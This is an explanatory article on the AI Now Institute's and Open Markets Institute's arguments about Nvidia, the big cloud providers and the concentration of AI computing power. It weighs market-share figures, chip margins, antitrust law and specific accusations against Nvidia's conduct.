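# The AI Now Institute and Open Markets Institute on Nvidia and the concentration of computing power

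## What is AI compute, and how strong is Nvidia's position in it?

The AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, two American research and advocacy groups, argue that a few companies control the computing power that AI depends on, and can therefore decide who builds AI and on what terms. They mainly criticise Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers (companies that rent out computing in their data centres). Nvidia responds that it wins customers on merit.

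Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded AI Now at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. The institute later left the university and, under Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, turned towards studying the power of the companies that build AI. Its funders have included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Open Markets comes from the American movement to revive antitrust law. Barry Lynn, a former business journalist, built it up as a programme of the think tank New America. New America parted with the programme in 2017, weeks after Lynn praised a European fine on Google, a large donor to the think tank. New America denied that the two events were connected. Open Markets has since received money from funders including the Knight Foundation and Omidyar Network.

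### From design to data centre

"Compute" can mean the number of calculations a task takes, the hardware alone, or a whole stack that runs from chips and programming software to cabling, servers and cooling. Vipra and Myers West describe these three uses in *Computational Power and AI*, the 2023 guide that set out AI Now's case. The dispute is about the stack, because some companies own several of its layers.

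Nvidia's B200 chip shows how the layers fit together. It is a GPU (graphics processing unit) of the Blackwell generation. GPUs were first made for drawing images, and they suit AI because they do many simple calculations at the same time. Any chip built or adapted for AI work is called an AI accelerator. Nvidia designs the B200 and AMD designs rival GPUs, but neither company owns a factory that could make them. Nvidia sends its design to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines.

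TSMC then packages the chip by joining two pieces of finished silicon to stacks of very fast memory made by other companies. Memory and packaging make up most of the production cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that the memory costs $2,900 and the packaging $1,100. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounts for less than 15% of the total.

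Manufacturers then build the chips into servers, which go into data centres owned mostly by very large companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A start-up that wants to train a model usually rents time on chips such as the B200 from a cloud provider instead of buying them.

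Several of these stages are chokepoints, which buyers cannot avoid and one or a few companies control. Nvidia is a bottleneck for its customers, but it also depends on suppliers that are bottlenecks, so it buys ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Buying ahead is sensible for a company whose sales have doubled in a year, but it may leave less factory capacity for others.

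### Training, inference and CUDA

AI uses compute for training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. In inference, the finished model runs each time someone asks it for a response. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months, while inference consists of small, separate jobs that keep arriving as long as the product has users.

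Nvidia's position in inference has not weakened much so far, even though inference should be an easier market than training for a rival chip to enter. A company can move one model to new hardware without changing anything else. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described the company's dominance as spreading from training deeper into inference.

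Part of the reason is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its GPUs. Nvidia released it in 2007 and has since added libraries of ready-made routines for the multiplications that AI models perform repeatedly. Its engineers tune these routines for each new generation of chips. CUDA does not run on AMD's GPUs or on Google's accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

Suppose a start-up wants to move from Nvidia to AMD. Most of its code is probably written using a framework such as PyTorch, which also works with AMD's software, so that part may need few changes. But its engineers must replace whatever they wrote directly for CUDA, check that the model still gives the same results, and tune it until it runs as fast as before. This takes time away from improving the product. Switching is worthwhile only if AMD's chip is cheaper or better by enough to make up for all this work,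 and the start-up has to judge whether it is before trying the switch.

FitzGerald (2026), in Open Markets' *The Corner Newsletter*, goes further, arguing that switching is extremely costly because developers must tailor all AI software to the chip it runs on. That is too sweeping for ordinary PyTorch code, though fair for the heavily tuned systems that run at the largest scale. FitzGerald is writing about TPUs at that point, and switching costs protect any established chip, not only Nvidia's. They matter less to the biggest developers, who can afford engineers for several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, has committed to using Amazon's Trainium accelerators for its models.

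### Nvidia's share, and what it is a share of

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods, was 74.8%, up from the 73.4% of a year before that Open Markets quotes. The company expects 71–72% in the following quarter. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that these were the first results since Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company for the time being. AMD's data-centre business had sales of $6.7 billion in the spring quarter, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) from Huxiu, a Chinese business news site. Nvidia's total revenue in roughly the same months was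 $96.2 billion.

Market share is harder, because somebody has to decide what the market is. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists the computing capacity that each big maker shipped, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at a common type of low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million of these units, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Nvidia's share then depends on which of the others go into the total:

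| Chips in the total | Nvidia's share of capacity shipped |
|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs (Nvidia and AMD) | 93% |
| Accelerators from companies that mainly sell chips to others (adding Huawei) | 89% |
| All five makers, including the chips Google and Amazon make for their own data centres | 65.5% |

Most published figures fit one of these rows. Huxiu's August 2026 figure of about 90% of the accelerator market is close to the second row. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths, which fits the third row. Epoch AI's figure of over 60% of all the capacity that makers have sold since 2022 also fits the third row.

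Nvidia's share depends on the unit of measurement as well as on which companies are counted. Google pays its suppliers roughly $4,000 for a sixth-generation TPU, while a buyer pays about $37,000 for a B200, and the chips differ much more in price than in speed. Nvidia's share is therefore higher in dollars than in computing capacity. Multiplying out Epoch AI's table for the third quarter of 2024 gives Nvidia 61% of the capacity shipped by the five makers and about 80% of the money spent on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its ranges span a factor of about two, that its numbers for Amazon are the weakest, and that speed on paper can differ from speed in use.

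A July 2024 letter from advocacy groups to the US Justice Department put Nvidia's share at 98%. Only a count of data-centre GPUs comes near that figure, and probably one for 2023, before AMD sold its MI300 chips in quantity. By the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's estimates already put AMD at about 9% of the two companies' combined capacity. Open Markets' newsletter gives Nvidia 85% of "AI chips", without a definition or source. The OECD cites an analyst's 2025 estimate with the same figure, and a count of spending that included some custom chips would probably give a share of about that size. The drop from 98% to 85% is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia lost ground between the two documents, since the figures may measure different things.

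Which total is right depends on the question. A start-up that wanted to buy accelerators in early 2026 could only rent TPUs from Google, not buy them, so the second row of the table was the realistic one for that buyer. This began to change in October 2026, when OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first big cloud company outside Google to offer them, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*.

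### What an 84% margin means

FitzGerald's newsletter backs the charge of monopoly pricing with one example. A Blackwell chip costs an estimated $6,400 to make and sells for up to $40,000. At $40,000, the difference is $33,600, or 84% of the price.

The cost figure is fairly well supported. It matches Epoch AI's estimate, and a Raymond James analyst separately arrived at about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware. But it covers only the chip module, and Epoch AI excludes the servers and racks in which Nvidia sells much of its output. The price is the top of the $30,000 to $40,000 range that Huang gave in 2024 and then qualified, because Nvidia would mostly be selling whole systems. The margin is 79% at $30,000 and 83% at $37,000, which Epoch AI uses as an average price.

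The $6,400 also leaves out research. Huang put the cost of Nvidia's recent GPU architectures and designs at more than $10 billion. But Nvidia is still very profitable after paying for research. In the October 2026 quarter, all operating expenses, including research, came to $9.2 billion, about 8% of revenue. Operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

Economists often measure such a margin with the Lerner index, which is the price minus the cost of making one more unit, divided by the price. The newsletter's figures give an index of 0.84. For a company that sets its price to maximize profit, the index equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. An index of 0.84 implies an elasticity of about 1.2, so Nvidia would lose only about 1.2% of its sales if it raised its price by 1%. It would lose far more in a market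 full of close substitutes, so these figures are strong evidence that Nvidia has some pricing power.

The margin does not show how Nvidia gained that power. The formula assumes that a company can make as many chips as it wants to sell, and Nvidia often could not. Its partners sold the older H100 for $30,000 to $40,000 when demand was at its peak and TSMC was short of packaging capacity. A shortage or a much better product can push a price far above cost without any misconduct, but an unlawful scheme to shut out rivals could produce the same margin.

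### The antitrust rules

American law also treats the two questions separately. Holding a monopoly is legal, and so is charging a monopoly price. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly through exclusionary conduct, which means shutting rivals out by means other than a better product, greater skill or luck. A plaintiff must prove both monopoly power in a defined market and exclusionary conduct.

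The first step again depends on what counts as the market. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Later courts have not treated those numbers as fixed thresholds. Still, the choice between the second and third rows of the table could decide whether Nvidia has a clear monopoly or a contestable one. The argument would depend on whether the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves limit what Nvidia can charge everyone else.

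The European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position under Article 102 of its founding treaty. Holding a dominant position is lawful, and EU courts presume dominance at a lower market share, starting at about 50%. The treaty lists unfair prices as an abuse, so a very high price can in principle break EU law even if it doesn't exclude rivals, but the European Commission seldom brings such cases.

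Mergers have their own rules in both the US and Europe. Authorities assess whether a deal is likely to harm competition, and they can stop it without proving that either company has done anything wrong. These rules cover deals such as Nvidia's agreement to acquire Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

If a company loses, the court or regulator must choose a remedy. Structural remedies change who owns what. A judge may order a company to sell a division, as happened to the telephone monopoly AT&T in the 1980s, or a legislature may impose structural separation, a rule that bars one company from owning two specified stages of a supply chain. Conduct remedies leave the company whole but restrict its behavior. For instance, it may have to serve all customers on equal terms or stop bundling, which means selling products together, or at a lower price together, to discourage buyers from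 getting one of them from a rival. Conduct remedies are easier to win and to reverse, but someone has to monitor the company for years to make sure it complies.

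## What does AI Now say concentrated compute does to AI?

Vipra and Myers West published their guide in September 2023, when buyers faced a long waiting list for Nvidia's H100. They argue that the cost of compute pushes AI developers into deals with the big cloud providers, that those companies then have reason to favour ever larger models, and that they gain political as well as economic power. The early steps of the argument rest on measurements, but the last step had little evidence behind it in 2023, and AI Now has since looked for more.

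### From larger models to political power

By 2023 most AI researchers had concluded that training a model with more compute improves it. The compute that went into AI models doubled every 21.3 months before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took hold around 2010, and every 5.7 months afterwards. Compute therefore went from growing about 1.5 times a year to growing about 4.3 times a year.

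Vipra and Myers West infer that anyone who wants to compete in large models must build one bigger than the current best. But in their figures, the trend split in 2015. Compute for the largest models then doubled every 9.9 months, while compute for ordinary models kept doubling every 5.7 months. The largest models used about 100 times as much compute as others of their time, but if both rates had continued, that ratio would have halved about every 13 months.

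A developer also needs the right chips. According to the guide, a large model would cost at least 33 times as much to build on accelerators made with an older manufacturing process. The guide's estimate for the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is about $50 million, so the same run on the older chips would have cost about $1.65 billion. That figure applies to a developer with no access to modern chips, which is closer to the aim of US export controls on China than to the situation of a start-up waiting for H100s. The start-up could still use the A100, Nvidia's previous generation, and the AI company MosaicML found the H100 only about 2.3 times as fast in training.

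Few companies could supply modern chips, and only TSMC could make the H100. Even Microsoft listed GPU availability as a risk in its annual report and reportedly rationed its own teams' access to GPUs. A start-up could not afford to build its own computing infrastructure, so it had to make a deal with a company that already had it. In early 2023, Amazon held 32% of the cloud market, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%.

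Cloud providers gave large AI developers deep discounts, and the deals could include a stake in the developer or exclusive rights. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, became its only cloud provider and gained the exclusive right to sell access to its models to cloud customers. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Google said that 70% of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, a figure that Vipra and Myers West advise readers to treat with skepticism. A start-up can use several clouds at once, so even an accurate count would not show how many depended on Google.

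The cloud providers have spent heavily on data centres and need to fill them. The guide applies the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of the "hardware lottery", in which a line of research can win because it suits the available hardware, whatever its other merits. Large models suit companies with large data centres, so those companies have reason to promote them, along with services that make it hard for customers to leave. The guide also accepts a simpler explanation, that larger models worked better. The incentive is real, but it is hard to separate from this explanation because both predict the same spending.

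The argument is weakest on political power. Vipra and Myers West mention policy advocacy as one way companies defend their position, but their examples mostly show governments coming to depend on the companies. The United States planned a National AI Research Resource to give academics more compute, because the largest academic model of recent years had used only 1% of the compute of the largest industrial one. Because chips were so scarce, the program would probably have needed a contract with one of the big cloud companies, so public money meant to widen access to compute would have gone to companies that already had it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute similarly argued that dominant manufacturers can easily capture American chip subsidies. The guide's seven antitrust proposals follow from this diagnosis.

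### CoreWeave and the rival chokepoints

The guide's account of CoreWeave, a cloud company that began as a cryptocurrency miner, shows that the companies with power over compute also use it against each other. In November 2022 Nvidia gave CoreWeave early access to the H100, and soon afterwards it invested $100 million in the company. By June 2023 Microsoft, short of GPUs itself, had signed a deal to rent CoreWeave's, potentially worth billions of dollars. In August CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders including Magnetar and Blackstone, with its H100s as collateral. (One passage of the guide suggests that Nvidia's investment was the collateral, but the loan was secured on the chips.)

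Lenders accept chips as security if they expect to be able to resell them, so the shortage that let Nvidia charge high prices also let CoreWeave borrow 23 times what Nvidia had invested in it. When Nvidia chose who received H100s, it in effect also chose who could raise money to compete in the cloud market.

Nvidia had good reason to want more competition among cloud providers, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among its most important customers and were all designing accelerators or already using their own. Vipra and Myers West explain Nvidia's preference for CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, a similar company, as an attempt to weaken the big clouds before they could take over chip design. Nvidia also entered the cloud business directly with a service called DGX Cloud. It leased servers in data centres belonging to Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but not Amazon, and rented them to AI developers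 at a premium.

The guide describes several chokepoints, and Nvidia controls only one of them. TSMC decides whose chips to make first, and Nvidia decides which cloud providers get scarce GPUs. The big cloud providers have power over AI developers and, because they buy so much from Nvidia, some power over it too. A measure that weakened one of these companies could strengthen another.

CoreWeave did not become much of a counterweight. It gave Nvidia another buyer for its chips, but the final customers were largely the same. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) reports that when CoreWeave prepared to go public, its financial documents showed heavy debts and an almost complete dependence on companies such as Microsoft, which used it to meet demand they could not handle themselves.

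### Is compute still scarce?

Compute is still scarce in late 2026, although chips are no longer the only thing in short supply. Nvidia's sales have doubled in a year and its gross margin has not fallen, which suggests that buyers are still competing for what it can deliver. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (2026), by AI Now adviser Frederike Kaltheuner and AI Now's EU policy fellow Leevi Saari, describes the market for building data centres as historically tight. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued in September 2026 that Europe could not close its compute gap with money alone and also needed faster permits and access to the electricity grid. Slow permits and limited grid access favour the large companies that already have data centres with power.

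The guide was less accurate about cheaper models. In 2023 it reported few signs that companies were seriously pursuing smaller models, and it cited research in which small models trained on the output of large ones copied their style but gained little of their ability. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. AI Now's 2025 chapter mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's o1. If that is right, imitation can transfer more ability than the guide suggested. However, the research cited in the guide also found that imitation works better with a larger base model, and DeepSeek's was very large.

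The guide also cited an OpenAI estimate that foreshadowed DeepSeek. By 2020, a developer needed 44 times less compute to match a model from 2012, mostly because of better algorithms. Matching an older model takes less and less compute, even as the cost of building the best one rises. A company with less compute can therefore enter the market if its customers accept a model slightly behind the best.

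AI Now replied that DeepSeek's success did not threaten the cloud providers, because models that reason at length before they answer still need a lot of compute to run, and the provider earns money on each answer. AI Now also cites the Jevons paradox, in which people can end up using more of a resource in total when it becomes more efficient to use. If the compute needed for an answer falls by 90%, total use rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. As evidence that use will rise, AI Now mainly cites Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who had a commercial interest in that outcome. Nvidia's later sales fit the prediction, although they partly reflect how much compute companies expect people to use in future.

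Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious test of the 2023 argument. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, call them the most serious counterargument to their view, since a start-up could run one and stop paying an American developer. The best ones are Chinese and trail the leading proprietary models by some months, a gap many businesses will not notice. A customer who chooses an open-weight model pays nothing towards the enormous training runs at the centre of the 2023 argument.

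Running an open-weight model still takes computing power, and the largest ones need GPUs reserved for them alone. A European cloud provider that buys those GPUs loses money until it has enough customers, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use spare chips for their own products. Kaltheuner and Saari found that in June 2026 the largest model offered by the German provider IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, which had last led its field in mid-2024. Scaleway, a French provider, was the furthest ahead, with a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025. The advantage of scale has partly moved from training to inference, where the guide had examined it less.

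How much of the 2023 argument still holds depends on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, based on whether models become interchangeable and whether they remain expensive to build and run. The 2023 argument fits best if models stay distinct and expensive. If they become interchangeable but stay expensive, very large companies still dominate, much as in the oil industry. If entry becomes cheap, the argument's first step fails. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, thinks the outcome is still open.

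### "Artificial Power" and the clouds

In March 2024 AI Now raised its concerns in a joint submission, listed among its publications, to the European Commission's consultation on competition and generative AI. It restated them most fully in June 2025 in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). That report's chapter on DeepSeek and CoreWeave, "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", argues that the big cloud companies profit from controlling the supply if compute stays scarce, and can deliver more at a lower cost if it becomes cheap.

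The second half of that claim holds only if customers find it hard to switch providers. Otherwise, when costs fall for every cloud provider, competition normally passes the savings on to customers. The chapter therefore puts more weight than the 2023 guide did on control over routes to customers, such as Microsoft's office software and Google's search engine. For the same reason, the price of compute alone cannot test the thesis. A better test would be whether the big clouds keep their customers and margins as compute gets cheaper.

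On the day Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% after the DeepSeek news, those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors evidently thought that cheap compute would hurt Nvidia and help the companies that buy its chips or sell products built on AI. The chapter mainly criticizes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Nvidia appears mostly as a supplier and as CoreWeave's backer. AI Now turned to Nvidia in an October 2025 article, which it lists as "The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy". China had just banned its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia's hold over its customers did not prevent the ban.

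The chapter also revises the account of OpenAI and Microsoft, whose relationship AI Now says has moved from exclusivity to mutual dependence. OpenAI no longer had to get all its compute from Microsoft, but in mid-2025 Microsoft was still entitled to 20% of its revenue and to a share of its future profits capped at $92 billion. By 2026 OpenAI had ties to both Microsoft and Amazon, and Anthropic to both Google and Amazon, so the most successful developers, unlike smaller start-ups, can now play one cloud provider off against another.

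The 2025 report is much more concrete about political power than the guide is. It describes how companies play state and local governments off against each other for tax breaks. A 2019 Indiana law exempts data centres from sales tax on electricity, while residents pay 7%. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would spend $492.6 million a year on power, so the state would give up about $34.5 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over fifty years. That sum assumes that the data centre would have come to Indiana without the exemption, which the companies would dispute. Even so, the exemption is evidence of companies winning favourable laws, and the guide largely lacked such evidence. AI Now staff went further in the Wall Street Journal in November 2025, arguing that public funds and regulatory changes already amounted to a bailout of the industry.

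### Europe, and Nvidia's part in it

AI Now first applied this thinking to Europe at length in *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection of essays that urged governments to challenge concentrated power in technology instead of entrenching it. Kaltheuner and Saari's 2026 series with Tech Policy Press looks at individual companies. *What Europe’s AI Market Actually Looks Like* (2026) introduces the assumption they set out to test, that more European AI companies would make Europe more independent.

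Lovable, a Swedish start-up valued at $6.6 billion, lets people build apps by describing them to a chatbot. It sends their requests to models from Anthropic and Google. In June 2026, Lovable announced a deal meant to increase its use of Google Cloud fivefold. Google's investment fund CapitalG had led its latest funding round. Anthropic appeared to be preparing its own app builder. Lovable depends on cloud providers partly through the companies whose models it uses, and those companies can also become its competitors.

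DeepL, a German translation company, trained its own models in a Swedish data centre and promised customers that their data would stay on its own servers. In April 2026 it told them that it would also use Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari give several likely reasons: multinational customers wanted the same service everywhere, live voice translation needed servers close to users, and a listing on Amazon's marketplace would make DeepL easier to buy. They accept that no European provider could have offered all this, but deny that Amazon simply had the better product. But fast service around the world is a real advantage of scale. The marketplace supports their case better, because its value comes from the customers Amazon already has.

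In a 2026 Fortune opinion piece, an investor also expected a European AI start-up to rely on Microsoft or Amazon for its cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70% of the European cloud market by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one*. But *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analyses that find neither Amazon nor Microsoft individually above the roughly 40% share that EU competition law usually requires for dominance.

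Critics can accept that Europe is dependent but reject AI Now's explanation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) recommends faster permits, more electricity and deeper capital markets, and opposes excluding providers because of their nationality. On that view, Europe's main problem is that it has built too little. Kaltheuner and Saari reply that new data centres would need customers, and only the leading American AI companies have enough demand to fill them. In October 2025, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung similarly argued that only leading AI developers could supply enough work for the EU's planned "gigafactories", and that Europe had just one such developer, the French company Mistral.

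The series gives Nvidia a much larger role than "Artificial Power" did. Kaltheuner and Saari call it the only private company with a strategic reason to spread inference across more providers in Europe. A few American companies buy most of its data-centre chips and are developing their own, so Nvidia supports smaller clouds such as Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain. It invests in them, gives them early access to new chips and promises to buy capacity they cannot sell. Nvidia is repeating its CoreWeave strategy on a larger scale and has run into the same problem, because many of these clouds now rent their capacity to big American technology companies.

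Nvidia is therefore an awkward ally for a European government. It can help a local cloud compete with Amazon, but the cloud then runs on Nvidia's hardware. Europe already relies on Nvidia for about 85% of its AI GPUs, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, a study for the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Saari and Wu (2026) warn that Nvidia's interests do not always match the European public's. One of their concerns is that the company releases new hardware every 12 to 18 months.

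By September AI Now's writers were less certain about which companies would gain most. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (2026), Kaltheuner and Saari consider two scenarios in which open-weight models become good enough for most purposes. In one, AI developers move into business software that customers cannot easily remove. In the other, models stop being scarce and the profits go to large cloud providers and hardware companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers. Nvidia would then have an interest in open-weight models spreading as widely as possible, since everyone who runs one needs accelerators. Many developers find and download those models through Hugging Face, a platform Nvidia has agreed to buy.

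## What do Open Markets and its allies accuse Nvidia of, and what have investigators found?

AI Now's writers treat Nvidia as one of several powerful companies. Open Markets has targeted it more directly by asking governments to investigate it. Investigators have since taken up many of the same questions, but no American or European authority has publicly charged Nvidia over how it sells AI chips.

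### Control of an input

Open Markets published its report "AI in the Public Interest: Confronting the Monopoly Threat" in November 2023, just before a joint event with AI Now in Washington. Alvaro Bedoya spoke there. He was then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. According to AI Now, Bedoya argued that big technology companies owned or controlled most of what a company needs to dominate AI, from semiconductors to the user interface.

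Open Markets Institute's December 2024 statement, *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai*, applied similar thinking to Nvidia. It argues that cloud and AI companies all need advanced GPUs and that Nvidia is the key supplier, which creates a bottleneck that threatens companies further down the chain. The worry is that, beyond setting prices, a supplier nobody can avoid may also decide which customers it serves first, what else they have to buy and how freely they can deal with its rivals. It can then influence which companies succeed in markets where it sells nothing itself.

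Max von Thun of Open Markets defended an American investigation of Nvidia in a Guardian article in September 2024. In a letter to Nvidia that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released in March, Senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal cited the article as their source for three practices that they said regulators had examined: bundling chips with software, restricting access to the best accelerators, and favouring companies in which Nvidia owns shares. Establishing whether Nvidia does these things requires evidence of its conduct, because the bottleneck theory explains only why it could.

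### The July 2024 letter

On 30 July 2024, ten groups tried to supply that evidence in a letter to Jonathan Kanter, who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division. The signers included Open Markets and the Demand Progress Education Fund, but not AI Now. The letter supported an investigation that the press had already reported, and all 22 of its footnotes cite press articles. Some of its charges have much better support than others.

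Open Markets and its allies accused Nvidia of selling chips, networking and software as a package that locks customers in. They gave no source, although nobody disputes that Nvidia sells all three. Its CUDA software works only with its own GPUs, and in 2020 it bought Mellanox, which makes the equipment that links GPUs together. But a company may legally sell a complete system because the parts work better together. The legal question is whether Nvidia forces customers who want one product to take another, or punishes them if they refuse. In August 2024 The Information reported that the Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia charged more for networking equipment when a customer also wanted chips from AMD or Intel. Proof that it did would be far stronger evidence against Nvidia than the fact that it sells the products together.

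The groups also wrote that concerns about bundling and price-fixing had already led to "antitrust enforcement action" in France. The article they cited reported only that the French regulator was going to charge Nvidia, and two years later the regulator had not done so. The mention of price-fixing, which normally means an agreement between competitors, probably comes from a June 2024 French study of generative AI that listed it among the possible risks from chip suppliers but did not find that Nvidia had done it.

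The groups also called Nvidia the "gatekeeper" that decides who receives chips from a limited supply, citing an August 2023 New York Times article on how Nvidia built its lead. The shortage was real, and Nvidia did choose among buyers. But an analyst in the same article thought customers would wait 18 months for an Nvidia system rather than buy a competitor's product that was ready to ship, which suggests that many preferred Nvidia's.

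As evidence that Nvidia charges premium prices, the groups cited a trade-press article about whether 550,000 H100s would be enough for 2023. Nvidia's margins leave little doubt that its prices are high, but the article is about a shortage, which suggests a lawful explanation for them.

The charge that Nvidia contractually blocks customers from dealing with competitors would be among the most serious in an antitrust case, but it has the weakest support. The footnote cites an article about the GeForce Partner Program of 2018, which concerned graphics cards for gamers. Manufacturers that joined reportedly had to reserve their gaming brands for cards with Nvidia chips, though they could still sell AMD cards under other names. Nvidia cancelled the program within months, after complaints. The program shows that Nvidia was once willing to restrict its partners, but it is not evidence of exclusive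 contracts for AI chips.

Finally, the groups wrote that Nvidia had "bullied its way" into AI investments by using access to scarce chips as leverage. They cited a report on Nvidia's growing investments in start-ups and a coming deal with Lambda Labs. There is good documentation of the investments but not of Nvidia using chip access to force its way into them. CoreWeave fits the accusation only loosely, because it got early access to the H100 before Nvidia invested in it.

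Nvidia helps smaller cloud companies pay for its chips, and this financing has since become a bigger issue. In August 2026, LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported that these arrangements could expose Nvidia to an antitrust suit. Nvidia had by then paused such deals, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). The pause suggests that the company took the risk seriously, though it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

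### Nvidia's reply and the shortage

Nvidia replied in 2024 that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. Huang has said that Nvidia's products save buyers so much in total costs that a competitor could not beat them even by giving its chips away. Warren and Blumenthal quoted this as a boast about dominance. It could equally mean that Nvidia's products are better, or that leaving CUDA would cost customers more than free chips would save them.

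The shortage could also explain some of the conduct. The senators themselves wrote that buyers had to wait because demand far exceeded supply. A seller that can't meet demand must either turn buyers away or raise the price until some of them give up. The ten groups objected to both Nvidia's rationing and its prices, but a lower price would have made the queue longer.

Rationing would still be a problem if Nvidia used it to punish disloyal customers. Huang told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to data centres that were not ready. Investigators could check this against Nvidia's records by comparing customers who placed similar orders at about the same time and were equally ready to install the chips. If those who also bought from AMD waited longer, Huang's explanation would not account for the difference.

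On the other side, Jonathan Ross, the founder of the rival chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it heard they were talking to a competitor. The July letter did not use his account. Ross had an obvious interest in the story and was passing on what others had said. He has worked for Nvidia since the end of 2025.

### Run:ai and OpenAI

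Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, makes software that divides a pool of GPUs among many jobs so that fewer chips sit idle. When Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2024, Open Markets and eight partners, including AI Now, asked the European Commission for an in-depth investigation. They feared that Nvidia would tie the software to its own GPUs or keep it from makers of competing chips. They also told the Commission not to be reassured by Nvidia's promise that Run:ai would be open source, arguing that technology companies often use that label in ways that strengthen their market power.

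The groups made their submission on 10 December, and the Commission approved the purchase without conditions ten days later. It thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, which is close to what Open Markets had argued, but found that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai's software. Open Markets called the decision a missed opportunity in *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* and urged regulators to be much more aggressive.

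Part of the groups' objection was about the future, since Run:ai's software supported only Nvidia's GPUs at that point. AMD lost only the possibility of using it later. In April 2025 Nvidia made Run:ai's core scheduling program open source but continued to sell the full platform. The release had some substance, but it was less than Nvidia's promise might have led people to expect.

The $100 billion plan that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025 raised a different problem, because Nvidia would be investing in one of its largest customers. In *Antitrust Concerns Loom Over Nvidia’s DC Conference*, the advocacy group Demand Progress said OpenAI would spend the investment on Nvidia's chips, and asked the FTC to investigate. It argued that such partnerships bring the benefits of a merger without the government scrutiny. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, an antitrust professor at Vanderbilt, said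 a financial tie to OpenAI could give Nvidia a reason to disadvantage OpenAI's competitors. Nvidia replied that every customer would remain a top priority, whether or not Nvidia held a stake in it, according to PYMNTS's *$100 Billion Nvidia-OpenAI Alliance Raises Antitrust Concerns* (2025).

The circular spending makes the stake cheaper for Nvidia only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. In that case, with a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would spend only about $25 billion to supply $100 billion worth of products, and would get its shares for about a quarter of their price. In a shortage, Nvidia could have sold the chips to someone else for the full $100 billion.

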